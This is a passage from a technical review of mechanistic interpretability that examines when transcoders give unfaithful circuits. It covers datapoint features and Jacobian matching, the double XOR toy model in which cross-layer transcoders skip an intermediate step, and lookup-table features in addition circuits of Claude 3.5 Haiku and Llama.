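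When Olah added this penalty, the datapoint feature disappeared. The features for inputs 1, 2 and 3 were still slightly rotated. This rotation would probably appear in a circuit diagram as weak edges between unrelated inputs and outputs. His memorisation score would miss such a small rotation, so its improvement makes the penalty look somewhat more effective than it was.

A transcoder could also satisfy the penalty without giving up its datapoint feature. Olah observed that transcoders can create features with large weights and very negative biases, which are barely active but have large gradients. He compares this to gradient masking, a problem in adversarial attack research. Suppose a transcoder keeps the datapoint feature and adds one that computes ReLU(100x_2 − 99.99) and writes −0.01 times its activation to outputs 1 and 3. On p its activation is 0.01, so it changes those outputs by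 only −0.0001. But the slope of its contribution to each output with respect to x_2 is 100 × −0.01 = −1, which cancels both false entries in column 2. Three such features, one per input, would remove all six false entries.

Under L1, the three extra features together add about 0.0004 to the penalty. An exact count of active features would remove this solution's advantage, since it uses four features on p and the correct one uses three. Olah reports that the tanh penalty helps significantly because it is closer to a count. But it is still very small for activations this small, about 0.0017 for all three by the formula above. He also suggests penalising the size of each feature's contribution to the Jacobian. That would work better here, because the penalty would be about 7.2 for this solution and 3 for the correct one.

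Even without evasion, a perfect match may be undesirable in a real model. If a concept is spread over ten neurons that also help to represent other concepts, Olah expects the concept's presence to give the Jacobian one strong component and nine weak ones. The weak components are side effects of superposition, and a transcoder that reproduced them would use features to represent noise. Choosing how much of the Jacobian to match therefore requires judgement, and the note gives no rule for it.

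These results all come from one repeated point in a function with a known answer. Olah describes the note as very preliminary, with low confidence throughout, and asks readers to treat it like early results from a colleague at a lab meeting. A single example is enough to show that datapoint features exist, so that claim needs little more evidence than he gives, but the claim that Jacobian matching removes them has much less support.

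### Jacobians in language models

No published language-model transcoder seems to have been trained with this penalty. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a survey by Sawant and Krejčí (2026), still describes Jacobian matching only as a proposed solution. Olah's acknowledgements mention colleagues working on how the ideas relate to real models, so unpublished tests may exist. The same team may now be less likely to follow up, since *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a substantial shift away from decomposing whole models and towards research with nearer-term uses in AI safety.

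In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues used the Jacobian to evaluate finished transcoders in the 18-layer model from the circuit-tracing work. The transcoders' Jacobians matched the original MLP's less well than those of the paper's proposed alternative, and the match appeared to get worse as the transcoders grew. In the alternative, each active unit multiplies the layer's input by its own matrix, so it can supply many independent rows of the Jacobian, while a transcoder feature can supply only one. The same limit stops the datapoint feature from matching the absolute value model on p.

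Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobians of a published transcoder and the original MLP in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B and found a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. The transcoder features whose encoder and decoder both closely matched a single MLP neuron reached about 0.3 by themselves, while all the other features together reached about 0.05. Under a slightly looser definition of a match, the unmatched features account for about 36% of the feature activity in that layer, so much of what an attribution graph would draw there has almost no counterpart in the MLP's local behaviour.

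A low score doesn't show that datapoint features are responsible, because superposition lowers it, and so does the limit of one independent row per active feature. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore also calculated the best score possible with the same number of active features. But a transcoder can reach that best score and still report false dependencies. In the absolute value model, the datapoint feature's Jacobian on p has a cosine similarity of 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 with the true one, which is the highest score any single feature can reach.

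The closest thing to a datapoint feature in Shabalin and Piotrowski's results may be the features for common two-word phrases such as "social security". For each of 1,500 phrases, they picked the single transcoder feature in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B that best detected it. The phrase appeared in the text that most strongly activated the feature in 75.6% of cases, compared with 0% for single neurons. These features could be the transcoder's shortcuts for frequent combinations, but the model might also use several neurons together to recognise a phrase. Shabalin and Piotrowski are uncertain whether the original model represents these features. Retraining the transcoder from a different random start wouldn't settle the question, because a feature caused by repeated text would probably reappear if the training data contained the same text.

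*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* proposes a similar-sounding method with a different aim. It trains SAEs on the input and output of a model component so that the Jacobian between their features is sparse, meaning it has few large entries. A sparse Jacobian isn't necessarily faithful. If the SAEs on both sides of the absolute value model each had a merged feature for p, one entry could connect the two merged features on p, whereas separate features would need three entries.

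### Failures of faithfulness and failures of simplicity

Olah sorts complaints about SAEs and transcoders into failures of faithfulness and failures of simplicity. In a failure of simplicity, the transcoder captures the model's true mechanism, but in a needlessly complicated way. His example is a continuously varying concept, which a dictionary might approximate accurately with many separate features. The resulting diagram would be harder to read, but a patient researcher could still learn true things from it.

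A transcoder trained on the absolute value model can add unnecessary nodes or give an unfaithful account of the computation. Suppose it learns two identical features for the positive half of input 1, each writing half the output. Its Jacobian is exactly right, and the only harm is an extra node. The datapoint feature replaces three nodes with one in the diagram on p, but makes the diagram wrong. Someone who preferred compact diagrams would therefore choose the unfaithful one. Olah considers faithfulness the more serious concern, though he thinks it is probably a matter of degree and that many complaints involve both problems.

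A faithful transcoder can still merge concepts. In the adding model, the merged feature with the looser rule has the correct Jacobian for every strength of a and b, so Jacobian matching would not favor splitting it.

Olah also expects unfaithfulness to have limits, because a transcoder replaces the model one step at a time. In his comparison, two sorting programs that had to have the same memory contents after every operation would probably have to be the same program. This constraint doesn't rule out the datapoint feature, because the feature's error lies within a single step. The constraint is weaker for a cross-layer transcoder, whose early features can write directly to later layers and act as a lookup table that hides a true intermediate step.

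## The double XOR model: a two-step computation redrawn as a lookup table

In a one-week research sprint, Lange, Dearstyne and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a small network to find out whether a cross-layer transcoder can hide a true intermediate step. They set the network's weights by hand, so they knew the right circuit in advance. The network computes

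(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

Each input is +1 or −1, and an XOR is true when its two inputs differ. There are two MLP layers with residual connections and no attention. The first layer has four neurons and the second has one:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

Neuron e gives 1 when a is 1 and b is −1, and f gives 1 when a is −1 and b is 1, so e + f is 1 exactly when a and b differ. Neurons g and h do the same for c and d. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so there is no superposition.

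| a, b, c, d | e | f | g | h | e + f + g + h − 1 | i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, −1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, −1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row both pairs differ, so e and h are both active and their sum exceeds the second layer's threshold. In the second row c equals d, so only e is active, and it reaches the threshold without exceeding it. The second layer is therefore an AND gate on two concepts, "a and b differ" and "c and d differ". Their interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1.

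### What the two kinds of transcoder learned

A JumpReLU CLT with 32 features per layer, trained on all 16 possible inputs with a strong enough sparsity penalty, reconstructed the outputs of both layers perfectly without ever activating a second-layer feature. It used only eight first-layer features. Four of them correspond to the four input combinations that make the whole expression true, and they write both the first layer's outputs and the final result. The other four each detect that one XOR is false and cancel the outputs that shouldn't be there. An input that makes the expression true activates one feature, while any other input activates two or three.

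A simpler feature of this kind shows how one step can replace two:

ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3)

On the input 1, −1, −1, 1 it gives 4 − 3 = 1. Flipping any input lowers the sum by 2, so the feature is inactive on the other 15 combinations. Four such features, one for each true combination, give the right value of i every time. On this input the two circuits look like this:

```
True model

  a ---1---+
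           +--> e: 1 + 1 - 1 = 1 ---1---+
  b ---1---+                            |

+--> i: 1 + 1 - 1 = 1
  c ---1---+                            |
           +--> h: 1 + 1 - 1 = 1 ---1---+
  d ---1---+

Lookup table

  a ---1---+                        +---1---> e
  b ---1---+                        |
           +--> "1, -1, -1, 1":  ---+---1---> h
  c ---1---+     4 - 3 = 1          |
  d ---1---+                        +---1---> i
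```

The second circuit leaves out the interaction between the two XORs. A first-layer feature now combines the four inputs, and e and h are side effects of that feature instead of causes of i. Olah's datapoint feature had the same fault within a single layer.

A researcher can distinguish the circuits by letting the first layer write e as usual but stopping the second layer from reading it. In the true model, i then drops from 1 to 0. The lookup table has no arrow from e to i, so it predicts that i will stay at 1. Ablating the second-layer neuron would be less informative, because that would also remove the second layer's contribution to a feature that two layers had built independently.

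Lange and colleagues also trained per-layer transcoders (PLTs), which recovered the two steps. The second-layer PLT learned weights only for e, f, g and h, and it activated only on true inputs. It couldn't get the final result from a first-layer feature, since PLT features write only to their own layer. But it could have learned the four lookup-table features instead of using e, f, g and h, because the raw inputs are still in the residual stream at the second layer.

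### Whether a circuit with the right outputs can be wrong

Some readers doubted that the CLT's solution was a problem. One argued that unfaithful circuits matter only if they lead to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the CLT on inputs other than +1 and −1. Lange, replying for the authors, liked the test but considered faithfulness a stronger requirement, because two models can use different methods and still multiply every pair of numbers correctly.

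The double XOR model comes close to being such a case. As long as all four inputs stay between −1 and 1, the simple lookup table agrees with the model everywhere, including at fractional values. In that range i is positive only if a and b differ by more than 1 and c and d do too, and then

i = ReLU(|a − b| + |c − d| − 3),

which is also what the matching lookup-table feature computes. Larger inputs do separate them. If a is 2, b is −1, and c and d are both 1, then e is 2 and the model outputs 1, while the lookup table outputs 0. The trained CLT relies on features that partly cancel, so it may go wrong sooner, but the post doesn't report the test.

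Blocking the second layer's access to e distinguishes the circuits on an ordinary input. It would be odd to exclude such experiments when judging how well a circuit predicts, since researchers draw circuits partly to find out where to intervene.

Another commenter pointed out that a single MLP layer can compute the whole function, so a one-layer CLT might count as faithful here. Lange answered that the CLT would not be faithful, because the real circuit has two steps.

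### Why extra decoder vectors cost almost nothing

CLTs let features write to many layers because a model sometimes builds one concept over several consecutive layers, each adding to the same direction without depending on what the others added. In such cases, known as cross-layer superposition, drawing the concept once is shorter and more accurate. In the double XOR model, however, the second layer reads what the first layer wrote and computes something new from it. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton et al., 2024) introduced the family of dictionaries that CLTs belong to, and warned that the causal descriptions they give would probably differ from the model's own.

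The sparsity penalty does little to make a CLT preserve the difference. Under TopK, only the number of active features matters, so a feature that is already active can write to every later layer without raising that number. JumpReLU CLTs usually have a penalty that also depends on the decoder's length. Ameisen and colleagues join all of a feature's decoder vectors into one long vector, multiply its length by the activation and a constant, and take the tanh. If a feature writes equally strongly to N layers, the joined vector is only √N times as long as one of its parts.

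The table compares the penalties when every decoder vector has length 1 and the activation times the constant is also 1.

| Penalty | One feature, one layer | One feature, four layers | Four features, one layer each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of active features | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Length of joined vector | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| tanh of that length | 0.76 | 0.96 | 3.05 |
| Sum of separate lengths | 1 | 4 | 4 |
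| tanh of that sum | 0.76 | 1.00 | 3.05 |

In the third row, the version Ameisen and colleagues use, writing to three more layers adds 0.20 to the penalty, while three more features would add 2.28. If an early feature can produce a later layer's output directly, the CLT lowers its penalty by leaving out the later feature.

The toy result fits this argument only in part. A CLT that copied the five neurons would have three active features on each of the 4 true inputs, one on each of the 8 inputs where a single XOR holds, and none on the remaining 4, for an average of 1.25 per input. The sparsest solution is a lookup table with one feature for each of the 12 inputs that activate any neuron, which averages 0.75. (These counts assume that output biases supply the "off" values. The PLT seems to have had such biases, since it reconstructed false inputs with no second-layer feature active.) But the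 CLT that the researchers analysed in detail learned a lookup table that averages about 2 active features, more than a copy of the true circuit would need. The experiment therefore shows that a CLT can skip a step, but it is weaker evidence that the penalty made it do so.

Google DeepMind's CLTs for the two smallest Gemma 3 models may have a further bias towards early layers. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) uses a penalty based on the number of active features, so extra decoders do not increase the penalty. The method also starts each CLT from single-layer dictionaries, choosing features from the earliest layers first. Each choice rules out the later features whose encoders best match the chosen feature's decoder. This removes duplicates, but it can also remove a later feature that uses the chosen one as an input. In the double XOR model, the feature for i would be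 the best match for e. Further training could restore such features, so the effect on the finished CLTs is unclear.

### Active features by layer

The circuits in real language models are not known, so Lange and colleagues tested two indirect predictions. They call this evidence preliminary. The abstract of the version at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, also describes it as preliminary and makes the same claims as the original post.

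The first prediction was that a CLT would activate more features in early layers than PLTs do. The researchers trained both types on GPT-2 Small with 100 million tokens of web text, 10,000 features per layer and an average L0 (number of active features) of about 12 to 15 per layer. They trained the PLTs for all layers jointly on a summed loss, so that the PLTs could also shift activity between layers. The CLT's L0 in the first layer was often more than three times that of later layers, while the PLTs' L0 was similar across layers.

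The comparison makes it unlikely that GPT-2's activations alone cause the imbalance, but it doesn't distinguish skipped steps from successful removal of duplicates. A concept that persists through ten layers may need ten PLT features but only one CLT feature, at the layer where it first appears, and this would also shift activity toward earlier layers.

A larger and more recent CLT spreads its active features across layers differently. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers. Their method keeps the 360 strongest features at each token and learns how to divide them among the layers. The average number of active features per token was 13.8 in layer 3, peaked at 14.4 in layer 16, and fell to 0.9 in layer 36. In the middle of the network, layers that were harder to reconstruct got more features. The early layers got more than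 their difficulty would suggest, which Zhuo and colleagues, citing Lange and colleagues, attribute to decoders that add little to the sparsity count. The last layers got few because earlier features already reconstructed part of their output.

This decoder effect therefore seems to be present in Qwen3-8B, but it doesn't push everything into the first layer. The JumpReLU CLT for Qwen3-8B also peaked in layer 16, so the choice of activation function doesn't explain the difference from GPT-2. The two setups also differ in model size, dictionary size and training data.

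Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how much of each feature's decoder norm is in layers after its own. In open CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the share was generally above 80% for features that don't resemble any single neuron. It was only about 50% for a distinct group of late-layer features with neuron-like encoders. A feature that writes equally strongly to its own layer and the next five would exceed 80%, so that figure is less extreme than it sounds. CLT features are also designed to write to later layers, so the measurement shows only that they could skip steps.

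### Attribution by layer

The second prediction concerned attribution graphs. Lange and colleagues compared an open CLT for Gemma-2-2B with Google DeepMind's PLTs for the same model. The prompts were an equal mix of memorised texts such as the MIT licence, sentences the researchers wrote, and random passages from the internet. The post gives the number of prompts as 60 in the text and 45 in a caption. For each graph, the researchers added up the positive edges from features in the first layer, then the first two layers, and so on, and divided each sum by the total.

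With PLTs, the share grew roughly linearly across layers. At that rate, the first two of Gemma's 26 layers would account for about 8% of the contribution. With the CLT, nearly all of it came from those two layers.

This is a large difference, but the experiment has weaker controls than the one on GPT-2. Different groups trained the two dictionaries, so the difference could come from their training as well as their architecture. Some of the CLT's early features are also active on almost any text. If these features have strong edges, they would raise the early layers' share without being informative about how the model handles a particular prompt.

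Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* used another CLT to build an attribution graph for GPT-2 Small on the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should complete with a number above 11. Active features were most concentrated in the later layers, but some still behaved like entries in a lookup table. One affected the output only when the starting year was between 06 and 14, and it promoted endings from about 10 to 30. Earlier research had found neurons in GPT-2 that favour larger years across the whole range of starting years. A CLT can thus replace a general rule with narrow cases without moving the computation to the first layers.

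None of this shows up in the usual quality scores. One of these, the replacement score, is the share of influence from the prompt to the output that travels only through features, avoiding error nodes. The lookup table for the double XOR model has no reconstruction error, so it would get a perfect score. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a joint report from several laboratories, found that CLTs for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B generally have better replacement scores than PLTs.

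### Two accounts of the MIT licence

The MIT licence, a short text that accompanies much software, grants the right to "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell" copies. Gemma-2-2B has memorised the licence and predicts "sell" after "and/or" with near certainty. Lange and colleagues drew the circuit for this prediction with each type of transcoder.

In the PLT graph, two groups of late features combine. One promotes all forms of "sell", including "sold" and "sale". The other is active on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them, such as "build" or "bake". The first group gets its input from features for the "and/or" construction and for software licences, and some directly from the licence's own words. On this account, the model applies its general knowledge of grammar to the licence and adds a small memorised correction.

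The CLT graph also has a feature for forms of "sell" and another that is active at exactly the commas in this list of verbs. Both connect mainly to features in the first two layers, which identify individual tokens or are active on everything. The researchers found no counterpart to the present-tense group. This graph suggests that the model has memorised the passage.

They then checked whether the present-tense features were specific to the licence. The features were active in the expected places in 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs, and in none of 20 control prompts. When the researchers steered the features to a moderately negative value, the model wrote "selling" instead of "sell". The same steering in a licence they had invented produced words like "publishing" and "printing".

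The invented licence is the best evidence here, because the model can't have memorised it. Gemma evidently has a general direction for verb form that affects the output in both texts. The steering result doesn't show that the model computes this direction the way the PLT does, or how much the direction contributes to "sell" without steering. The researchers acknowledge that the CLT's account of the licence could be correct and that the intermediate step could be an artifact of the PLT.

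One commenter thought the case showed only that this CLT had missed one middle-layer feature. Lange replied that this was the point of the post. The authors claim that the penalty encourages CLTs to miss such features, and they were working on more cases to support this. One omission doesn't show which view is right, since every dictionary leaves something out. The authors' explanation would be much stronger if CLTs with other sizes and random starts also lacked the present-tense feature while matching PLTs kept finding it. In an 18-layer model, a CLT also collapsed the intermediate steps in a chain of facts about Copenhagen.

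### Attempts to make skipping more expensive

The authors' preferred remedy is to add up the lengths of the individual decoder vectors, so that writing to four layers is penalized four times as much as writing to one. They hadn't tried it, but Jakob Hansen had while training CLTs for Qwen3 models, and he reported little change in how L0 varied between layers. The decoder lengths also became more varied, which made the constant inside the tanh harder to set. Hansen suggested adding a separate penalty on decoder length.

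The tanh is a likely explanation (see the last row of the earlier table). It never exceeds 1, so an active feature that writes to four layers adds at most 1 to the penalty, however one measures its decoder, while four separate features still add about 3. Adding up the lengths of the decoder vectors removes the single feature's advantage only if the penalty keeps growing with length, as it did in the original crosscoders. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues added up the lengths in that work, and noted that joining the vectors gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the total number of active features. Hansen's result is therefore weak evidence of how the remedy would work without the tanh.

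Another suggestion is to penalise large differences in L0 between layers. For comparison, Zhuo and colleagues trained an extreme version, a CLT with exactly 10 active features in every layer. Unexplained variance rose from 27.07% to 27.64%, and the replacement score fell from 0.617 to 0.577. These changes are small, but equal L0 across layers doesn't guarantee faithful circuits. Early features can still write to later layers, and a layer that does very little would have to activate unnecessary features.

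A third option is to limit how many layers a feature can write to. In an 80-layer model, a window of five layers would cut the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400. Lange and colleagues expect this to prevent the longest jumps, though a feature could still skip steps within its window. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues tried windows of different sizes in crosscoders, hoping to keep most of the benefit with less compute. The loss changed fairly steadily as the window grew from one layer to all of them, with no obvious best size. They didn't measure faithfulness, so a short window might still be worth its higher loss. Preventing the skipped step in the double XOR model would require a window of a single layer, which turns the CLT back into a set of PLTs.

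## Addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku: when a two-concept feature is correct

The lookup table for the double XOR network was wrong because the network computes its answer in two steps. Ameisen and colleagues also found lookup-table features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but these features may be correct. Haiku completes the prompt "calc: 36+59=" with 95, and the attribution graph contains a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Arithmetic is a good place to study such a feature because researchers can run every two-digit problem and see exactly when it is active.

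### The graph for 36 + 59

The active features on the "=" token form several paths. One works out the last digit of the sum. The others estimate the size of the sum, with low or moderate precision. In simplified form, with the size estimates drawn as one path, the graph looks like this:

```
36: ends in 6 ---+
                 +--> "6 and 9" ---> sum ends in 5 ---+
59: ends in 9 ---+                                    |

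+--> sum ends in 95
36: about 30 ----+                                    |
                 +--> rough sum ---> sum near 92 -----+
59: about 59 ----+
```

The two results together determine the answer, because the only number between 88 and 97 that ends in 5 is 95. Almost none of the features represent the full answer until the last few layers.

The "6 and 9" feature is one entry in a larger table. In the replacement model's weights, features that promote numbers ending in 5 receive input from "6 and 9", "7 and 8" and other such pairs. Ten of the 100 ordered pairs of last digits have a sum ending in 5. A complete table would need 100 features, unless some features covered several pairs.

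### Operand plots

To see what each feature does, Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 problems from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99. An operand plot is a 100-by-100 grid with the first number on one axis and the second on the other. The colour of each point shows how active the feature is on that problem. Different kinds of features produce different patterns:

| The feature is active when | Pattern in the plot | Problems |
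|---|---|---|
| the first number ends in 6 | ten straight stripes parallel to an axis | 1,000 |
| the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9 | a grid of separate points | 100 |
| the sum ends in 5 | evenly spaced diagonal lines | 1,000 |
| the sum ends in 95 | two diagonal lines | 100 |

For two-digit addition, the operand plot describes the feature completely. The usual method, reading texts that activate the feature, is much less reliable. When Ameisen and colleagues labelled the addition features from such texts, they mistook a "6 and 9" feature for a "sum ends in 5" feature, because numbers ending in 5 came next in the texts. The plot rules this out, since a "sum ends in 5" feature would also be active on 7 + 8. They also had trouble telling whether some features responded only to a few inputs or just seemed to because those inputs were common in the texts.

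With the wrong label, the diagram would have gone straight from the last digits of the two numbers to the last digit of the sum, leaving out the step that combines them, which a single feature can't perform.

### The parallelogram constraint

Take a unit that reads the residual stream at the "=" token, before anything has combined the two numbers. The stream then contains one part that depends on the first number, x, and another that depends on the second, y. The unit takes a weighted sum of the stream, so its pre-activation has the form

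f(x, y) = u(x) + v(y) + c

The functions u and v can have any shape. Whatever they are, the following two sums contain the same terms:

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = u(1) + v(4) + u(2) + v(3) + 2c = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

Suppose the unit is active when f exceeds a threshold t. If it is active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is greater than 2t, and so is the right side. At least one term on the right must then exceed t, so the unit is also active on 1 + 3, which is 4, or on 2 + 4, which is 6, and so no single unit can detect "the sum is 5" in one step.

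Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint. In an operand plot, the four problems are the corners of a square. A unit that is active at two opposite corners must also be active at a third, so it can't produce a clean diagonal line.

A "6 and 9" feature satisfies the constraint because it is active at only one corner. If u is 1 when the first number ends in 6, and v is 1 when the second ends in 9, then ReLU(u + v − 1) is the AND gate from the two small models. A later unit can add the outputs of ten such features to get "the sum ends in 5".

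The constraint also limits how a feature can handle the order of the numbers. A feature that is active on both 6 + 9 and 9 + 6 must also be active on 6 + 6 or 9 + 9. So a table that handles both orders needs either a separate feature for each order or features with extra responses, and those responses would be visible in the features' operand plots.

### Whether the model needs the conjunction

Ameisen and colleagues conclude that addition requires an intermediate step, and that the lookup-table features represent it. The cross-layer transcoder does require such a step, because each of its features applies a threshold to a weighted sum. It would therefore need some kind of intermediate features no matter how Haiku adds, so finding them in the graph is only weak evidence about Haiku itself.

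According to the paper, Haiku's neurons work in the same way, so no single neuron can detect "the sum is 5" in one step either. But many neurons can write to the same direction in the residual stream, and their total doesn't have this limit. This is an inference from the mathematics, and Ameisen and colleagues did not test it.

Let s be the sum of the two last digits, and suppose three neurons in one layer compute ReLU(s − 4), ReLU(s − 5) and ReLU(s − 6). They write to the same direction with weights 1, −2 and 1.

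| Problem | s | ReLU(s − 4) | ReLU(s − 5) | ReLU(s − 6) | Total written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 + 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 + 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 + 4 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 + 9 | 15 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 0 |

The total is 1 when the digits add up to 5 and 0 otherwise. Each neuron satisfies the constraint (the first is also active on 2 + 4), but the total doesn't. Three more neurons, with thresholds of 14, 15 and 16, would do the same for 15, the only other sum of two digits that ends in 5. Six neurons in a single layer could therefore write "the sum ends in 5" without any of them representing a pair of digits.

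A sparse dictionary might still represent this model as a lookup table. On 6 + 9, four of the six neurons are active, while a lookup table needs only one active feature. The sparsity penalty favors the single feature, just as it favored a single "blue square" feature. The "6 and 9" feature in Haiku's graph could therefore be a copy of a real neuron or the transcoder's substitute for a total that many neurons contribute to.

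For many open models, even the first half of the argument fails. Gemma, Llama and Qwen models have gated MLPs, in which a neuron passes one weighted sum through a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by another weighted sum. A neuron that computes ReLU(s − 4) × (6 − s) gives 1 when s is 5, zero when s is 6 or at most 4, and a negative number when s is greater than 6. Its output is positive only when the sum is 5, so it detects that sum in one step. The smooth functions that real gated MLPs use instead of ReLU also allow this. A transcoder feature still can't detect a single sum this way, so a transcoder for such a model would have to replace one neuron with several features.

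### What suppressing the features establishes

Ameisen and colleagues checked the graph by reversing the sign of each supernode's activation in turn and observing the effect on later supernodes and on the answer. They got these results for 36 + 59:

| Suppressed features | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| "ends in 6" | 98 |
| "ends in 9" | 91 |
| "6 and 9" | spread over a range of 5 |
| "sum ends in 95" | spread over a wider band |

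Suppressing either number's last digit also suppressed the "6 and 9", "sum ends in 5" and "sum ends in 95" features, but left the size estimate mostly intact. Suppressing the rough sizes of the two numbers weakened the size estimate but did not affect the last-digit path. These results are good evidence that the paths are separate, because the effects passed through several steps and the researchers' method of building the graph did not guarantee them.

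These two results can't show how Haiku combines the digits, because a lookup table and the six threshold neurons would both give a wrong last digit if they lost one of their inputs. Doubling the remaining digit would explain only one of the two answers. Suppressing the 6 gives 98, which the model could reach by adding 9 + 9 to get 18 and keeping the 8. But suppressing the 9 gives 91, and adding 6 + 6 in the same way would give 92. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such numbers.

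The experiment on the "6 and 9" feature addresses the question more directly, but it has the same weakness as ablating the merged feature in the two small models. The answer spreads out, so the directions the feature writes carry information about the last digit. But the answer would also spread out if six neurons had written that information together and no unit in Haiku detected the pair.

The size of these effects is also hard to interpret. Setting features to zero often didn't change the answer, so the researchers set them to negative values. They typically tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. These choices are reasonable for testing whether a path exists, but not for measuring how much of Haiku's addition goes through it.

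### Periodic representations of numbers

Kantamneni and Tegmark, whose work Ameisen and colleagues discuss, describe addition in language models in terms of circles. On a clock face with ten positions, each step is a turn of 36°, so the digit 6 is at 216° and the digit 9 is at 324°. Adding the angles gives 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, the position of 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that models store each number in a few directions related to its size and to its remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. Keeping only these directions preserved much of the models' ability to add, which fits a method that adds angles on several such clocks.

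This account is partly compatible with lookup-table features. Take a unit whose pre-activation is the sum of two waves:

cos(36° × (x − 6)) + cos(36° × (y − 9))

The unit reaches its maximum of 2 when x ends in 6 and y ends in 9. For any other pair of last digits it is at most 1 + cos(36°) ≈ 1.81. With a threshold of 1.9, the unit therefore responds to this pair and no other, and its operand plot is a grid of separate points. With a threshold of 1.5, it also responds to neighbouring pairs such as 5 + 9 and 6 + 8, and each point becomes a small patch. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted neurons with thresholded sums of waves like these, and Ameisen and colleagues found that some important features in Haiku have similar operand plots.

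The accounts differ on whether the digits combine through a table with a separate entry for each pair or through one rule, adding angles, that covers every pair. A model could approximate angle addition with many neurons that respond to broad, overlapping patches, each pushing the result towards the right position on the clock. A transcoder might then cut this smooth pattern into separate pairs. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their features may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation, and that some of the less important, roughly periodic ones may be artifacts. But their graphs also include features for numbers that start with 9 or 95, which waves can't describe, so the periodic account also seems incomplete.

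### Comparing features with neurons

If Haiku has its own unit for "6 and 9", some neuron should read and write roughly the same directions as the feature. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared features with neurons in this way for 13 open transcoders on Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They call a feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both have a high cosine similarity to the same neuron, usually above 0.6 or 0.7. Chance can't explain such matches, because two random directions in the 2,560 dimensions of Gemma 3 4B typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

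Because these models have gated MLPs, each neuron has two input vectors. Shabalin and Piotrowski used the sum of these vectors for the neuron's positive activations and their difference for its negative ones, and treated the two cases as separate units.

Neuron features were a small share of most dictionaries but a large share of the active features. In one of Google's transcoders for Gemma 3 4B, they made up 7.2% of the features in the second half of the layers but 53% of the active features there. Across all 13 transcoders, that share of active features ranged from 14% to 59%. Neuron features were less common in the early part of most attribution graphs, so the comparison is more informative about late steps than early ones.

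A feature can match a neuron without responding to exactly the same inputs. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature was active only about a third as often as its neuron. This could matter a great deal for arithmetic, because if a neuron responds to a patch of neighbouring digit pairs and the matching feature has a higher threshold, the feature can look like an exact "6 and 9" detector even though the neuron isn't one.

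Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested whether features reappear when the transcoder starts from different random values. They trained two TopK transcoders with about 260,000 features each on the same layer. Of the 14,200 neuron features in one, 12,600 (89%) had a close match in the other. Only about 3% of the remaining features did. Quadrupling the width to a million features raised the number of features with a match only from 20,400 to 22,000.

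This makes most of the other features look arbitrary, but the result depends on the training method. A JumpReLU transcoder of similar size had about 13,000 neuron features and 67,000 features that reappeared, and the researchers cannot explain the difference. Reappearing is also weak evidence that a lookup-table feature belongs to the model, because the sparsity penalty would favour the same feature in every training run.

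The features a transcoder learns depend strongly on the directions its encoders start from. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the encoders at neuron directions instead of random ones, the share of features with an encoder similarity above 0.5 to some neuron rose from 11% to 92%. The transcoder reached the same loss sooner. Two dictionaries can therefore describe the same layer about equally well with very different features.

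### The addition neurons in Llama

No one seems to have published a comparison between Haiku's lookup-table features and its neurons. The closest case is Llama 3.1 8B, where Feucht and colleagues traced much of the model's addition to 28 neurons in layer 18. These neurons respond periodically to the numbers, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and write to a space of only 16 dimensions. Setting all 28 to zero lowered the model's accuracy from about 94% to 23.6%.

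A table with one unit for every ordered pair of last digits would need 100 units. The 28 neurons provide 56, even if each neuron's positive and negative activations count separately, so this layer can't contain a complete table of that kind. Llama may have table entries elsewhere, since some of its accuracy survived.

Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for transcoder features that write to the same 16-dimensional space. They found 87 in one of the three dictionaries they tested, which has 131,072 features. Of these, 63 had decoders that closely matched one of the 28 neurons, and their operand plots resembled those of their neurons, with an average correlation of 0.78. The other 24 matched less well. Only 10 of them were active on addition problems, and no single neuron had a similar plot. The researchers could predict their activations only by using all 28 neurons together.

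Removing the contributions of all 87 features lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. Removing only those of the 63 well-matched features lowered it to 75.2%, and removing only those of the other 24 had no noticeable effect. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that the 24 are probably artifacts of incomplete training.

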